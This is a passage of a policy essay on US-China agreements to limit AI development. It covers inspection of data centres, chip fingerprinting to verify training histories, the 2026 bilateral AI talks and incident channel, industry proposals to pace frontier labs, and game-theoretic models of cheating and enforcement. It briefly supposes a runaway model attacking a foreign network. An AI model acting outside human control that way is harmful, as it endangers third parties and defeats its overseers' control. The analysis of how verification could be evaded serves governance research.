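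Suppose a country breaks the rules at one of 40 declared data centres, and inspectors visit ten at random every three months. They have a 25% chance of visiting the offending site each time and a 68% chance of doing so within a year. If they recognise the violation when they see it, that is fast enough for the earlier example in which cheating had to stay hidden for 21 months, but too slow for the one in which six months was enough. Random visits to declared sites cannot find an undeclared one, so inspectors would also need satellite images, electricity records and spies. Outsiders can already do part of this work, as they did with Huawei's flagship data centre.

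The hardest task is to check what the chips have been computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they hold. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips. The owner would have to produce a training history that matched the fingerprints, and inspectors could rerun small parts of it to see whether it was genuine. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a way of checking such histories that caught many kinds of forgery. But they tested it only on small language models, and not in a building controlled by a hostile government.

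*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. The layers include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Whistleblowers need no new hardware, but an engineer who reported a secret project in China would be taking a far greater risk than one in California.

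Monitoring tools that already work could support a coarse agreement, such as a limit on new data centres above a certain size, because both countries would see a large violation during construction. Neither country could yet verify a ban on letting AI do AI research without human help, which is the development that worries many supporters of restraint most. Such research might need fewer chips and be undetectable from outside a building.

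### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to resume them at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities. They are probably right, but if Chinese officials also expect this, they will disclose as little as possible.

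On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but it also removed the concession that China most wants and that the United States could most easily trade for restraint.

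President Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both on 26 September, with the next round of talks due in November. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and used that name for the dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

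The incident channel could help if a runaway model attacked a foreign network and the victim mistook the attack for sabotage. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

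Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

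It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen two days later, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Their meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Elsewhere in the interview he said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, which is a much broader promise.

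The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

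Even a broad promise to keep humans in control of military force would leave both AI projects free to grow. A general can approve every strike an AI system proposes while engineers train its successor as fast as they can. There is a precedent for such a promise, since Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders give up little by making these promises, because they want to keep that control anyway. The promises are also nearly impossible to verify, for the same reason Vaynman and Volpe give for military AI in general.

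The talks have at least continued through serious disputes. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi still planned to meet again in Miami in December. Regular talks would help if the two governments ever wanted to negotiate limits on AI, though so far they have not said that they do.

### Proposals to slow down

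Pressure for limits has come mostly from inside the AI industry. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could start work on these tools before they agreed to use them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for the most advanced laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a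 much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But a compulsory wait would also hurt the leading companies, because they are the ones with a much stronger model to hold back.

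An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so the wait must be no longer than the American lead. If the lead is two to three months, as Asia Society estimates, a single wait could use up all of it. If it is six to nine months, as Dan Wang thinks, the United States could wait two to four times before China caught up. Both calculations rest on the assumption that the wait delays everything else a company does, which is too pessimistic, since its engineers would go on improving products and running tests. Even so, repeated waits would require either a growing American lead or a similar Chinese rule.

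### Would China cheat?

China might well have more reason to cheat than the United States because it is behind. Suppose the United States would develop AGI first 80% of the time if both countries kept to the same pace. That chance would fall to 55% if China accelerated alone and rise to 95% if the United States did. With the same A and B as before, cheating brings the United States an extra 120 and China an extra 200. If the shared loss from cheating is between 120 and 200, the United States would keep the agreement and China would break it.

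These numbers assume that China badly wants to be first. If its leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, or are content to copy, they gain less by cheating. Chinese officials also have reason to distrust the United States, where private companies do much of the AI development, administrations change, and a president has left an arms treaty because it was inconvenient. The payoffs give both countries a motive to cheat, though American critics of a pause often treat cheating as a Chinese problem.

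### Would the leader lose most?

How much the leading country loses depends on the kind of limit. If both countries froze their stocks of chips, the United States would keep roughly its present sevenfold advantage. If they agreed to cap the size of training runs at a level both could reach, the American advantage would matter much less, since neither could use more chips on a single model than the cap allowed. The United States would therefore prefer the freeze, while China would prefer the cap.

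The 1972 freeze was also unequal, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054. Washington could accept this because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. An unequal bargain is easier to accept when each side leads in something. China might accept fewer chips in return for access to American models or an end to some export controls.

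A country that feels trapped in second place may not stay in an agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. It resented the ratio and let the limits lapse at the end of 1936.

An agreement also gives the leader a benefit that the follower does not get. The leader is closest to building a system that it might fail to control, and it may also expect to be attacked when it comes close to superintelligence. An agreement removes some of that danger. Whether this outweighs the lost lead depends on how large the leader thinks those risks are, and therefore on c.

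### Who enforces an agreement between equals

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement. The threat of sabotage, as in MAIM, might serve as a backstop, and other countries could add the trade penalties described in the previous section, but neither would reliably compel a nuclear power to comply. Both governments would therefore have to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it.

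The main penalty for cheating is that the other country can leave the agreement. If China cheats, the United States can resume its own project, and China loses the restraint it wanted. The same threat sustains cooperation in the repeated version of the RAND model. It works only if the honest country discovers the violation in time and can restart quickly, and if the cheat fears a race more than it values its head start. China has good reason to fear an American return to racing at full speed. The United States would fear a Chinese return less while it had seven times as many chips as China, so the threat to leave is stronger when the United States makes it, as it was in 2001.

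If one country cheats for four months before the other notices, and the other needs a month to restart its own work, the cheating country gains five months. That matters little if AI capability doubles every year, but if it doubles every month, the cheating country's AI will be 32 times as capable as it would otherwise have been. Leaving the agreement is therefore a reasonable penalty while progress is fairly steady, but a poor one once AI is doing most of the research, because the other country may by then be unable to catch up.

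A country can restart faster if it keeps its chips installed and its research teams together during the pause. But anything that speeds up a restart also makes cheating easier. The agreement could require some chips to be stored under joint guard, so that neither country could take them back without the other knowing at once. Both would then face a similar, visible delay before they could race again, and inspectors would have more time to warn of a violation.

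Rewards could achieve some of the restraint that punishment cannot. In the RAND model, a country that comes second receives a payoff of B. If a credible promise by the leader to share the benefits of AGI raised B from 200 to 800, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 200 to 50. That is less than even the lower shared cost of 100, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Such a promise would be hard to believe, since a country with superintelligence might no longer need anything from its rival. It would be more convincing if the sharing began early, with access to today's models and medicines, while each side could still take something away from the other.
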